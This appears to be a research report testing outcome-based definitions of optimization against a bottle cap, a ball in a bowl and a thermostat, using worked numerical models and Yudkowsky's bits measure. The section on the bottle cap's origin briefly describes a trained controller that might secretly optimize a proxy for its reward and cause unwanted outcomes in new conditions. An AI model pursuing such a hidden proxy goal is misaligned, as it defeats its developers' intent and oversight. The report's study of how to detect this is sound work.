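# Bottle caps, bowls and thermostats as tests of outcome-based definitions of optimization

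## The three systems and the definitions they are used against

Optimization, in mathematics and computing, means finding the input that makes some function as large or as small as possible. Researchers in agent foundations, who try to say exactly what an agent is, want a wider notion that fits trees and building crews as well as computer programs. *Optimization*, a wiki page by Dovetail, a research group in that field, briefly defines it as steering the future into a smaller region of the space of possible states. Researchers define the word differently, and no formal definition is generally accepted. People tend to feel that they know optimization when they see it, according to Dovetail's *Defining optimization*, but that feeling is little help in doubtful cases. The group wants a better definition because it believes the danger of powerful AI systems comes from their ability to optimize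 their surroundings strongly.

An outcome-based definition classifies a system by the results it brings about, whatever goes on inside it. In a well-known example, *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move into a small set of states, the target set, from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction. It must still do so after perturbations, which are changes someone makes to it from outside along the way. "Optimizing system" refers to the whole system, while "optimizer" refers only to the part of the world that does the optimizing, as distinct from what it acts on. The measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is also based on results, but it is how improbable the outcome would have been without optimization.

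*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) gives a very spare definition of good regulators, rather than optimizers. It starts from an agent, its environment and a "good set" of their joint states, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty set of joint states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The definition does not explicitly require a sensor, a heater or a plan.

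Outcome-based definitions are attractive because they don't refer to what is inside a system. Flint can apply one definition to a program computing the square root of two, a crew building a house and a growing tree. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) surveys the related question of how to detect goals, and notes that the agent in such a framework can be a human, another animal, a neural network or any other program. Nobody has to agree beforehand on what a goal looks like in a brain or in a network. This helps with large networks, because no engineer can tell what such a network does by reading its billions of numerical weights.

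Under an internal-search definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches among options using an objective represented inside it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the standard version in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They exclude a bottle cap because it does no such search, however well it holds the water in.

### How a counterexample counts

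The persistent problem with outcome-based definitions is that everything brings about some outcome, so a definition that counts any outcome as a goal is uninformative. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat so broken that its output always sets the room to 20 °C, which can still be described as having the goal of setting the room to 20 °C. The paper also notes that a rock can be described as having the goal of rolling down a hill.

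A definition of optimization produces a false positive when it includes a system that isn't an optimizer, and a false negative when it excludes one that is. Suppose a chess program examines thousands of positions before each move but loses every game to a stronger opponent. A definition that requires the program to bring about wins would exclude it. Most people would call that a false negative, because the program is clearly choosing moves based on how likely they are to lead to a win.

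The same case can count against a definition as either a false negative or a false positive. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a measure by MacDermott and colleagues that rates a mouse in a maze by how well its moves fit the hypothesis that it is trying to reach the cheese. If the cheese is removed, no route is better than any other. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the measure is then zero, but it is zero however the mouse moves, so zero is also the highest available score. If zero means "no goal", a mouse that is looking for cheese is a false negative, and if it means "as good as any behaviour could be", a mouse wandering at random is a false positive. This problem arises because results depend both on having a goal and on being able to reach it, which are separate matters.

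How serious a counterexample is depends on what the definition is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes descriptive definitions, which have to match existing usage, from explications, which keep the central uses of a word and stipulate the rest. A descriptive definition is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones either. An explication can be acceptable despite some mismatch with usage. For example, set theorists define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}, which makes x a member of a member of the pair. That isn't part of what people ordinarily mean by a pair, but it is harmless because the definition still meets the one requirement that matters, that two pairs are identical exactly when their components match.

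Someone who proposes an outcome-based definition may respond to a counterexample by accepting that the system is an optimizer. Dovetail does this for simple systems that settle into a resting state, classing them as boring optimizers and agents as the interesting kind. Flint likewise counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system, though a weak one. Neither accepts the bottle cap as an optimizer, and neither do Hubinger and colleagues. The cap is therefore the strongest of the three counterexamples, because almost anyone would consider it a false positive. A ball in a bowl is a false positive only for people who think optimization requires more than settling. The thermostat is harder to classify than either. It has a sensor and a set point, the temperature it is set to hold, so someone who wants a minimal example of an optimizer might well pick it, but an internal-search definition excludes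 it along with the cap.

### Three small models

Whether a loosely described system counts as an optimizer depends on the description, so this report uses a numerical model of each of the three. The models and calculations below are original to this report.

The bowl has a radius of 10 cm, and a ball sits in it at a horizontal distance x from the lowest point. A marble in a dry bowl would overshoot the bottom and roll back and forth. This ball moves as if through syrup. Drag kills its momentum almost at once, and its speed at any moment is proportional to the slope beneath it. If the slope steepens in proportion to the distance from the middle, the motion follows

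dx/dt = −kx, with k = 1 per second.

The solution is x(t) = x₀e^(−kt), where x₀ is the starting distance. A ball released from the rim is 3.7 cm from the bottom after one second, 1 cm after 2.3 seconds and 1 mm after 4.6 seconds. It never reaches the bottom exactly, so a target set around the bottom needs some width, and the choice of width will affect any test that measures how small the target is. The basin of attraction is the inside of the bowl. A ball placed 11 cm from the middle is on the table and stays there.

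In the bottle cap example, a bottle filled with half a litre of water stands in a sealed room of 50 cubic metres. In the model, each of the roughly 1.7 × 10²⁵ water molecules is simply either inside the bottle or outside it. While the cap is on, no molecule enters or leaves. With the cap off, all the water eventually evaporates, since 50 cubic metres of dry air at 20 °C can take up more than 800 grams of vapour. Each molecule may then be anywhere in the room, and because the bottle makes up one hundred-thousandth of the room's volume, about one molecule in 100,000 is inside it at any moment. The cap scores well on some measures of optimization because it makes such a large difference to where the molecules end up.

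The thermostat belongs to a heated room at temperature T, with the outdoor temperature at T_out. The room follows

dT/dt = −a(T − T_out) + K(T* − T),

with a = 0.1 per hour, K = 0.9 per hour and the set point T* = 20 °C. The term with a is the leak through the walls: the room loses a tenth of a degree per hour for each degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. The term with K is the thermostat and its heater, which together add 0.9 degrees per hour for each degree by which the room falls short of 20 °C. Above 20 °C this term turns negative, so the unit has to be able to cool as well.

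The room stops changing when the two terms cancel, which happens at

T = (aT_out + KT*)/(a + K) = 18 + 0.1 T_out.

The room settles at 18 °C when it is 0 °C outside and at 19 °C when it is 10 °C outside. It never reaches 20 °C because this kind of controller heats only in proportion to the shortfall. At 18 °C, with 0 °C outside, the room loses 1.8 degrees per hour through its walls, and the heater replaces that much only when the shortfall is 2 degrees. A controller can remove the gap by also adding up the error over time; a University of Exeter teaching page on oven control shows that adding this integral term eliminates the steady-state error. The simpler version is more useful here, partly because its imperfection is visible. Most household thermostats are even simpler and only switch the heating on or off, but varying the running time gives a graded effect. *Design of a Comfortable Home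 HVAC Thermostat* (Haidekker, 2014) gives the example of a furnace that holds the temperature by running for 8 minutes in every 30. The number of minutes needed depends on the weather, which is why the thermostat has to sense the room temperature.

Without the thermostat, K is zero and the room follows the outdoor temperature with a lag. On a freezing day, it falls from 18 °C to 6.6 °C in ten hours and to 1.6 °C in twenty-four. If the outdoor temperature rises by 10 degrees and stays there, the unheated room ends up 10 degrees warmer and the room with the thermostat 1 degree warmer.

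Under the good-regulator definition, whether a thermostat qualifies depends on the room's temperature, so the same unit can qualify on one day and fail on another. If the good set is 19 to 25 °C and the outside temperature is a steady 10 °C, the room can stay at 19 °C indefinitely, and the thermostat qualifies. If the outside temperature is a steady 0 °C, the room drifts down to 18 °C from any warmer start, so it cannot stay within any set of good states, and the thermostat fails. The bottle cap qualifies in any weather if the good set is "all the water inside", since the water never leaves that state. This is acceptable for a definition of regulation, but it would be a problem for a definition of optimization that used the same conditions.

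The three systems differ most clearly when they start away from their targets. A ball pushed 6 cm up the side of the bowl returns to within a millimetre of the bottom in about four seconds. The thermostat brings a room that has cooled to 5 °C on a freezing day back above 17 °C in three hours. If someone takes a 5 ml spoonful out of the bottle and screws the cap back on, the bottle stays at 495 ml, because the cap only preserves the current state and, unlike the bowl, does not move anything to a different one.

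Like the ball in the bowl, a room with a thermostat returns to a resting value, but it does so through a sensor that registers the temperature and a heater whose output changes with the reading. This difference does not appear in the equations. If y is the room's temperature minus its resting value of 18 °C on a freezing day, the thermostat's equation is dy/dt = −y, with time in hours. The bowl's equation is the same but on a faster timescale. Someone who sees only a record of y, without its units, cannot tell whether it came from a heated room or a ball in syrup. A definition that separates the thermostat from the bowl therefore has to use something besides the path back to the target.

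### Where the bottle cap comes from

Daniel Filan introduced the bottle cap example in a post in August 2018, crediting Abram Demski with somewhere between half and all of it. Filan was worried about reinforcement learning, which trains programs by rewarding good results. A programmer uses it to select a controller, a neural network that takes in observations and returns actions. Without the programmer knowing, the controller might itself be optimizing, choosing actions that score well on some measure that has so far correlated with the reward. It could then cause unwanted outcomes in new conditions. Filan wanted a definition that people could check against the controller's code to find out whether it optimizes before they run it.

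Filan used the bottle cap to challenge a family of definitions that compare what happens with and without a system in place. For the cap, that comparison seemed to give the wrong answer. Hubinger and colleagues used the example a year later to introduce the internal-search definition, Flint worked through it in 2020 to show that his own definition excludes the cap, and Dovetail calls it the canonical example of its kind. Filan later judged that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet produced the definition he had asked for.

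An outcome-based definition could classify all three systems correctly and still be of little use to Filan. Applying it requires running the system, or simulating it closely enough to learn what it would do, and he hoped to avoid that step for a dangerous controller. The definition could still help people who can only observe behaviour, such as a biologist studying a colony of bacteria or an auditor who may query a company's model but not inspect its internals.

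### How much a test may look at

Tests of optimization differ in what the person applying them has to know. The scale below, which is this report's own, sorts the tests by the access they require. Each level includes the ones before it.

1. Whole-system behaviour. The tester may watch the system, start it in different states and disturb it, without dividing it into parts.
2. A marked-off part. The tester also knows which part is supposed to be doing the optimizing, and may take it out or put something else in its place.
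3. The part's states and links. The tester can see what varies inside the part and what each of those things responds to, and may interfere with a single connection.
4. The algorithm. The tester knows the procedure that the part carries out.

At the first level, a tester with one thermometer in the heated room and another outside can find the resting temperatures of 18 and 19 °C and time the room's return after a disturbance. These measurements show that something pulls the room toward 20 °C nine times as strongly as the walls pull it toward the outdoor temperature, but the tester can't tell from them whether it is a controlled heater or good thermal contact with a large mass at 20 °C. At the second level, the tester can switch the unit off, see the room drift toward the outdoor temperature, and conclude that the pull toward 20 °C depends on the unit. At the third level, the tester can warm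 the sensor alone so that it reads one degree too high. On a freezing day the room then settles at 17.1 °C instead of 18 °C, which shows that the heating depends on the reading. At the fourth level, the tester can see the rule the unit follows. The unit subtracts the reading from 20 and multiplies the result by a constant, and it never compares options.

The bowl is already hard to test at the second level, because the tester has to take out the optimizing part and none of the candidates (the ball, the bowl and the Earth's gravity) is an obvious choice. Flint thinks that this problem is common and that many optimizing systems do not divide into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. The division is easy with the bottle cap, but a rigid piece of plastic has almost nothing to show at the third level and runs no algorithm for the fourth.

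Even at the first level, someone has to decide what the target is before checking whether the system reaches it. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. Even if that conclusion goes too far, the verdict on the thermostat may depend on whether the target is "20 °C", "between 19 and 25 °C" or "warmer than outside".

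The gap between the third and fourth levels is trivial for a thermostat but very wide for a trained network. An engineer can see and change every weight and connection in the network without knowing what procedure they implement. Filan's programmer is in this position.

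## Comparing the outcome with and without the part

One way to find out whether a part is optimizing something is to take it out and see whether the results get worse. The definitions that Filan challenged with the bottle cap say that a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective scores much higher than it would if the system did not exist or were doing something random. The part's gain is then

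gain = objective with the part in place − objective with the replacement in its place,

where the replacement may be nothing at all. If someone switches off the thermostat on a freezing day, the room ends up at 0 °C instead of 18 °C, so the thermostat's gain is 18 degrees.

Filan attributes definitions of this type to Yudkowsky, whose measure in bits is the subject of the next section, and to Caspar Oesterheld. The work of Oesterheld's that fits best is *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015), which is about ethics. Preference utilitarians want to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, so in a purely physical world they have to say which lumps of matter have preferences, and for what. Oesterheld works with cellular automata, which are sets of cells that change state by fixed rules. A structure is a pattern that fills some of the cells, and a utility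 function u assigns a score to each possible history of the world. Leaving out the time at which the structure exists, the probability that it has the utility function u is

P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure).

P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximize u would have put this structure in those cells. P(u) is how plausible u is before anyone looks at the structure, and it is lower for more complicated objectives. P(structure) is the probability of the structure whatever the objective.

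This is more careful than comparing the outcome with and without the part. Empty cells are only one of the patterns that could fill the space, and the probabilities of all the patterns add up to one, so a structure gets less credit if many others would have served u equally well. Oesterheld also points out that people don't usually think an object wants to increase entropy (roughly, disorder), since entropy nearly always increases with or without it.

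This calculation shows how Oesterheld's formula could apply to the cap. Like the others in this section, it does not come from a published source. Suppose 1,000 objects could go in the neck of a bottle and 10 of them seal it. A chooser who wants to keep the water in picks the cap with probability 1/10, and an indifferent chooser picks it with probability 1/1,000, so the cap is 100 times as likely under the first hypothesis. If "keep the water in" takes 5 more bits to describe than indifference, its prior is 1/32 as large, and the odds are still about 3 to 1 that the cap has this goal. If it takes 10 more bits, the odds are about 10 to 1 against. Oesterheld accepts that the priors are ultimately subjective, so whether the cap has a goal under his formula depends on which priors someone chooses.

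### The cap and the liver

The simpler comparison does give a definite answer for the cap. Suppose a bottle of water stands on a kitchen shelf for a year, and the water counts as kept if at least nine-tenths of it is still there at the end. The chance of keeping it might be 99% with the cap on, 20% with a hole in the cap and 5% with no cap, because the water can evaporate and someone can knock the bottle over. The cap's gain is then 94 percentage points over no cap and 79 over a cap with a hole. Filan denies that the cap is optimizing anything. In his view it is a rigid object, and the optimizer is whoever designed it to keep water in.

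Filan did not find the bottle cap example very compelling, because Yudkowsky's definition can exclude the cap on the grounds that it is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer. Filan's second example, his own liver, is harder to dismiss because a liver is complicated and has no short mechanical description. If it failed, he would die and stop earning, so his bank balance would be much lower. He also found it hard to think of anything else the liver could do, given how the rest of his body works, that would make him much richer. The liver breaks down toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion, but by this test it is also an excellent optimizer of his bank balance, which is absurd.

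The liver example also shows that a part's gain measures how much the result depends on that part, not the part's share of the work. Suppose a person saves £500 a month. Over a year, the liver's gain is about £6,000, since without it the person would have died almost at once. The heart, the lungs and the brain each have the same gain, because each is also indispensable, so the gains of the four organs add up to about £24,000 even though the person saved only £6,000. The test also doesn't identify a single objective, since the liver would have a large gain in finished pages too if the same person spent the year writing a novel.

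### Repairs to the test

A commenter replied to Filan that both of his examples are products of powerful optimizers. An engineer wanted water to stay in bottles, and evolution favoured bodies that work. The commenter proposed keeping the test but concluding instead that a system with a large gain is downstream of an optimizer of that objective. This seems right for the cap. Filan answered that the Earth's crust would then be downstream of an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be far fewer of them without the crust, and that his liver would be downstream of an optimizer of his income.

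The commenter then added that the system must be causally downstream of the optimizer, meaning that the optimizer helped to bring it about. This rules out the crust, which is much older than any hotel developer. It doesn't always rule out the liver, because someone might pay for a liver transplant out of their salary, and their efforts to earn money would then have helped to bring about the new liver.

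More basically, the repair doesn't answer Filan's question about trained controllers. Every trained controller is causally downstream of a training procedure that optimized for reward, and a successful one gets more reward than a random network would. The repaired test would therefore give the same answer for a controller that plans ahead and one that has only learned a fixed list of reactions. It also makes the result depend on an object's history. A manufactured bowl is downstream of someone who wanted a bowl, but a hollow of the same shape in a rock is not, even though a ball behaves identically in both.

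Another suggestion was to take account of mediation by looking for a part's nearest effect. The liver affects the bank balance only by keeping its owner healthy, so it would be better to call it an optimizer of health. This seems sensible for the liver but gives the wrong answer for the thermostat, which affects the room's temperature only through the heater. If someone fixed the heater's output by hand, the thermostat would make no difference to the temperature, so by the same reasoning it optimizes the heater's output. In the model, however, that output is only the means of keeping the room's temperature nearly constant, and it halves when the outdoor temperature rises from 0 to 10 °C.

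The commenter who suggested mediation also pointed out that if a nearer effect is always a better description of the goal, everything ends up as an optimizer of its own exact physical effects. The commenter proposed penalizing complicated objectives, perhaps relative to the concepts of the person applying the test. "Keeps the body healthy" would then be a good description of the liver for a layman, while a medical scientist, for whom the biochemistry is fairly simple, would prefer the detailed one. But "a high bank balance" is also a simple objective, much simpler than a list of what the liver does to the blood. A penalty on complexity favours it unless the requirement about mediation is strong enough to outweigh the penalty, and nobody has said how to balance the two. The penalty helps even less with the bottle cap, since "the water stays in the bottle" is about as simple as an objective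 can be.

### Whether the question has an answer

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is an optimizer. He agrees that a person trying to make money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimizing system, and that the system needs the person's liver. But he thinks there is generally no answer to which part is doing the optimizing. He compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is the true source of a car's motion because the car stops without it. He recommends dropping the concept of an optimizer in such cases and asking only about the whole system.

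This explains the organs' excessive gains well. If no single part is saving the money, it isn't surprising that a test for the part responsible credits each one with the full £6,000. But following Flint's advice in every case would leave Filan's programmer without the answer they need about the network itself. They would learn that the network and its surroundings together form an optimizing system, but the push toward the target might come from the surroundings, and the network might be no more than a fuel pump. The programmer also couldn't tell whether replacing the network would remove the danger.

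In Flint's account, the question has an answer in some cases. He says that a robot moving a vase divides clearly into an optimizing part and a part it acts on, while a tree does not. A definition of "optimizer" that worked for robots but left trees undecided could be useful, provided that it included a way to tell the two kinds of case apart.

An unfinished post, *draft the optimization toolbox*, suggests finding the boundary by experiment. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose cells are either on or off. The experimenter starts with a board that optimizes strongly for something, changes a group of cells, and runs the board again to see whether it still does. If it doesn't, the optimizer is located in those cells. But some optimizers aren't in any particular place. The post gives evolution as an example: if someone destroyed any one square mile of the Earth's surface,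 living things would fill it again.

According to the post, this procedure produces false positives. Changing some blank cells might create a moving pattern that crosses the board and destroys the optimizer, as an asteroid might. The blank cells were not part of the optimizer, although it needed them to stay blank. Changing one cell at a time should make such accidents rarer, since a destructive pattern usually takes several cells. But this doesn't help with the liver, because removing it always stops the person from earning money. The test was supposed to distinguish parts of the optimizer from things the optimizer only needs, and it doesn't do that for the liver.

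### Optimizers that make no difference

So far the failures have been false positives. Filan later found false negatives by adapting the Frankfurt case, a thought experiment from moral philosophy. As he explains in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a Frankfurt case is meant to refute the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. For example, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. She doesn't know that a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided not to. The chip never activates, so she seems to be responsible even though she could not have avoided shooting him.

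In Filan's version, he is playing the board game Go fairly well, imagining the results of different moves and choosing those that make a win more likely. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he dies, vanishes or starts to play very badly. If Filan's chance of winning is 70% and Shin's would be 99%, Filan's gain is −0.29, so by the removal test he is optimizing to lose. Scrambling him instead of removing him gives the same result, because Shin would still take over.

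One reply to Filan defends the test by changing the goal. It says that if the player only wanted his side to win, failing to let Shin play was a shortcoming, but that he was optimizing well for a different goal, such as winning by himself. With that goal his gain is 0.70, since he can't win by himself if he isn't there. But changing the goal in this way would let anything pass the test. The cap is indispensable to the goal "this cap keeps the water in", and so is the liver to the goal "this liver cleans the blood". The commenter recognizes that any behaviour could count as perfect optimization for behaving in exactly that way, and wants to allow only simple goals, but "this cap keeps the water in" is still fairly simple.

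The commenter also thinks mistaken agents are a problem for this test. Suppose a woman has lived all her life in a room with a button that destroys beautiful paintings, but everyone has given her convincing evidence that it creates them. She likes paintings, so she presses it regularly. Comparing the world with and without her would suggest that her goal is to destroy paintings. To avoid this, the tester would have to consider all the worlds she might be in, given her evidence, and work out what pressing the button does on average. That requires either one set of prior probabilities for every agent, which makes agents with different priors look foolish, or some way of reading each agent's own beliefs. Reading beliefs requires much more access to the agent than removing a part does.

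The same thing happens with thermostats, without any hidden beliefs. Put two of the model's thermostats in one room on a freezing day, each with its own heater and both set to 20 °C. The two pulls add up, so the room settles at

T = (2 × 0.9 × 20) / (0.1 + 2 × 0.9) = 18.9 °C.

If either of the two thermostats is removed, the room settles at 18 °C, so each has a gain of 0.9 degrees. A thermostat alone in a room has a gain of 18 degrees. It has the same sensor and follows the same rule in both cases, but its gain is about 95% lower when the room has a second thermostat.

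A standby thermostat reproduces Filan's case exactly. If it is identical to the main thermostat and switches on the moment the main one fails, the room stays at 18 °C either way, and the main thermostat's gain is zero. If the standby unit is more powerful, with K = 8.9 per hour, the room settles at 19.8 °C after a failure. The main thermostat's gain is then −1.8 degrees, even though the heater it controls supplies all the heat in the room.

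Removing both thermostats together reveals their effect, because the room then falls to 0 °C. The tester could try removing groups of parts as well as single ones. But a room with ten candidate parts has 1,023 groups, and some would have a large gain only because they included a thermostat along with the sofa. The tester could reasonably count only groups that lose the effect if any member is dropped. This gives the right answer for the two thermostats, but the cap and the liver still pass because each is a group of one.

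### What goes in the gap

Shin and the standby thermostat are, in effect, backups that take over when someone removes a part. Even without a backup, the tester has to decide what to compare the part with. Filan's description of the test allows comparing it with its absence or with random behaviour, and a typical part of the same kind is another natural choice. These three comparisons can give very different results.

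Suppose someone replaces the thermostat with a broken one on a freezing day, and the broken one's heater is jammed at a fixed output between 0 and 4 degrees per hour, with every value equally likely. The room then settles between 0 and 40 °C, on average 10 degrees from 20 °C. The working thermostat leaves it 2 degrees from 20 °C, so its gain is 8 degrees instead of 18. If the replacement is another working thermostat of the same model, the gain is zero.

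Suppose the ball's starting positions are spread evenly over the inside of the bowl, and the objective is for the ball to end up within 1 cm of the middle. On a flat table, the ball stays where it starts, which is close enough to the middle only 1% of the time. In the bowl, it always ends up close enough. A bowl hammered out of shape, so that its lowest point could be anywhere, gets the ball there no more often than the table does.

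| Part and objective | Gain over nothing | Gain over a damaged part | Gain over an ordinary replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap: chance of keeping the water | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Bowl: chance that the ball ends within 1 cm of the middle | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Thermostat: degrees closer to 20 °C | 18 | 8 | 0 |

Comparing a part with an ordinary replacement removes all the false positives, but only because the test then measures whether the part is better than others of its kind. A weaker thermostat with K = 0.4 per hour would bring the room to 16 °C and have a gain of −2 degrees, even though it heats the room toward its set point all day.

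We can also make a comparison without replacing the part. *draft the optimization toolbox* proposes measuring how far a system moves up an ordering of outcomes from its starting state, and subtracting the average for a set of starting states. It suggests this would let people talk more precisely about caps as optimizers. But the choice of set then matters in the same way as the choice of replacement. The cap gets a lot of credit if most of the bottles in the set are open, but none if they all have their caps on, because the average bottle then keeps its water too.

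*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post that compares several ways of measuring optimization, makes the choice explicit by assuming a default probability distribution over outcomes. The default can represent what would happen if the agent did not act, or if it took some standard action. A commenter objects that finding the right default is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, so anyone measuring how much optimization went into getting one must already know how likely a taco was without it. The objection is fair to raise against the removal test too. For a thermostat in an otherwise unheated room, replacing it with nothing is a sensible default, because switching the unit off is possible and has a predictable result. It is much less clear what a person's life would be like with no liver but no other change, or which random network is the right substitute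 for a trained controller.

The removal test needs the second level of access. If nothing replaces the cap and there is no backup, the cap passes, which is a false positive. The thermostat also passes, but it fails if there is an identical standby unit. The bowl passes if the tester treats it as the part, but the test does not show that this is the right choice, since gravity has the same gain of 0.99.

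## Measuring how small a target is hit

Yudkowsky's measure is based on how likely an equally good outcome would have been without any optimization. To apply it, the tester ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and chooses a baseline, which gives each outcome the probability it would have without the optimization being measured. If p(x) is the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as x, the optimization power of reaching x is

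OP(x) = log₂(1/p(x)) bits.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes. If all eight are equally likely, the chance of doing at least that well is 2/8, or 1/4, so the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst zero. Yudkowsky takes a logarithm because the probabilities can be extremely small. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he points out that someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

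Adding a minimum score would turn this measure into a definition. A system would count as an optimizer only if its outcome scored at least, say, 20 bits. This would exclude nearly all lucky accidents, since an outcome drawn at random from the baseline has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of scoring that high. The question is whether it would also exclude trivial systems that reach their outcomes reliably.

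A high score isn't always evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagines knowing in advance that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would score that high only once in 1,024 tries.

### Scores for the three systems

None of the calculations for the bowl, cap and thermostat in this section comes from a published source.

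Suppose the baseline for the bowl is that the ball is equally likely to be anywhere inside it. The region within 1 cm of the middle is 1% of the area of a bowl with a 10 cm radius, so a ball that ends up there scores log₂(100), or 6.6 bits. To score B bits, the ball has to get within

r = 10 × 2^(−B/2) cm

of the middle. For 20 bits this is about 0.1 mm, and for 100 bits it is about a tenth of the radius of a proton. The model ball can do either if the tester waits. It gains 2.9 bits every second, so even from the rim it reaches 20 bits in 7 seconds and 100 bits in 35.

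A real ball would stop sooner. If friction holds it half a millimetre from the lowest point, it scores 15 bits. Even without such friction, random collisions with the surrounding molecules would keep it moving slightly, limiting the score to about 59 bits for a 5-gram marble in a bowl 5 cm deep. A minimum of 20 bits would therefore create an unintended distinction, excluding a rough bowl but including a very smooth one.

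Raising the minimum score until it excludes every bowl would also exclude clear cases of optimization. A chess player who beats an equally strong opponent scores only 1 bit if the baseline is a typical player of the same strength, who would win half the time.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised the related worry that climbing the only hill in a landscape seems less impressive than finding the highest of many peaks, even if a random choice would be equally unlikely to hit either summit. Yudkowsky answered that he was measuring the size of the target, not the effort needed to hit it, and that a problem that is hard for one mind can be as easy for another as water running downhill. He added that if easy problems required no optimization, playing checkers would require none, because a program can now play it perfectly from the opening position. This defence is reasonable, but it means that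 the ball's 6.6 bits count the same as 6.6 bits from any other source.

The cap scores far more. If the baseline is that each water molecule could be anywhere in the sealed room, the chance that a given molecule is in the bottle is 1 in 100,000, so keeping it there scores 16.6 bits. The baseline treats the molecules as independent, so their probabilities multiply and their bits add up, and keeping all 1.7 × 10²⁵ of them in scores about 3 × 10²⁶ bits. Typing a book of a million letters without a mistake scores only 4.7 million bits if the baseline is random typing on 26 keys, so any minimum score high enough to exclude the cap on this baseline would also exclude every author.

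But people don't expect water in an open bottle to spread evenly through the room in an afternoon. If the baseline is an upright open bottle that keeps its water 98% of the time, the cap scores log₂(1/0.98), or about 0.03 bits. If the baseline is another capped bottle, the cap scores zero.

For the thermostat, suppose the baseline is an unheated room that has settled at the outdoor temperature, which is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 30 °C. Temperatures closer to 20 °C rank as better. On a freezing day the thermostat keeps the room at 18 °C. An unheated room would be at least that close to 20 °C a tenth of the time, so the score is 3.3 bits. A minimum score of 5 bits would exclude this outcome but include a ball within 1 cm of the middle of its bowl.

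The thermostat scores higher in mild weather. When it is 10 °C outside, the room settles at 19 °C and the score is 4.3 bits. If it is exactly 20 °C outside, the room settles at exactly 20 °C and the score is infinite, even though the heater is off and an unheated room would reach the same temperature. The measure depends only on the outcome, so it doesn't separate the thermostat's effect from the weather's. The tester can also raise the score by counting more days. If the baseline treats each day's weather as independent, keeping the room within 2 degrees of 20 °C for 30 days scores about 100 bits.

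| Outcome | Baseline | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ball within 1 cm of the middle | Anywhere in the bowl | 6.6 |
| Ball within 1 cm of the middle | Another ball that has settled in the bowl | 0 |
| All the water in the bottle | Each molecule anywhere in the room | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| All the water in the bottle | Upright open bottle | 0.03 |
| All the water in the bottle | Another capped bottle | 0 |
| Room at 18 °C on a freezing day | Unheated room in random weather | 3.3 |
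| Room at 18 °C on a freezing day | Room with another thermostat of the same model | 0 |

A minimum number of bits is therefore meaningless until someone fixes the baseline, the length of time and how finely to divide the outcome. Without these, two people who both set the minimum at 20 bits could still disagree about whether a bottle cap counts as an optimizer. Yudkowsky also required that no better mechanical description of the system exist.

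### Finding a baseline

The baseline is hard to specify even for a system that clearly contains an optimizer. Suppose a friend drives a visitor to an airport through ten junctions, with three possible turns at each and only one route that works. If the baseline is a driver who turns at random, arriving scores 15.8 bits. But the visitor expected to arrive, and if that expectation is the baseline, the score is close to zero. To get 15.8 bits, the visitor has to leave the driver's destination out of the baseline while keeping everything else they know about the car and the roads.

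A critic of the measure argued that this requires drawing a boundary around the agent before measuring it, so the method can't be used to find agents. Altair replied that people can usually imagine such a deletion well enough to get meaningful results. To judge someone's competence, for instance, he would compare them with a typical person in the same situation. He also thinks one could follow Flint's approach and consider all the system's possible trajectories instead of deleting the optimizer.

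Altair has developed Yudkowsky's measure in a series of drafts, using two examples set on a barren planet whose surface is hidden by cloud. In one, space probes land all over the planet and roll to the bottoms of craters. In the other, a rocket carries samples from the planet back to Earth. Altair counts both as optimization, even though the rocket depends on sensors, computers and engines, while the probes would reach the bottom of a crater with almost anything inside them.

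He accepts that the scores depend on what the observer knows. A probe found at the bottom of a crater surprises someone who sees only a round planet and expects the probe to stay roughly where it lands, but not someone with a map of the craters. For the rocket, the baseline could treat the samples as equally likely to be anywhere in the space containing both planets. It could also be limited to outcomes that use the same amount of fuel energy, or to orbits with that energy that pass through the launch site. The more of these facts the baseline takes into account, the less surprising the samples' arrival is and the lower the score. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* gives the example of an asteroid collision, which is also less surprising and scores lower if astronomers predicted the asteroid's path years ago.

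### Scoring the change instead of the outcome

Altair calls Yudkowsky's quantity absolute optimization because it is a property of a single state. It therefore doesn't distinguish a system that has improved from one that was in a good state all along. A typical state has a positive score. If p(x) is again the baseline probability of doing at least as well as x, a state halfway up the ranking scores 1 bit, and one better than three-quarters of the baseline scores 2.

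To measure improvement, he defines relative optimization as the change in the score when a system goes from state x to state y:

Ω(y | x) = log₂(p(x)/p(y)).

A system that stays where it is scores zero, and one that gets worse scores below zero. If the ball rolls from 2 cm to 1 cm from the middle, the part of the bowl at least as close to the middle as the ball shrinks from 4% to 1%, so the ball scores 2 bits.

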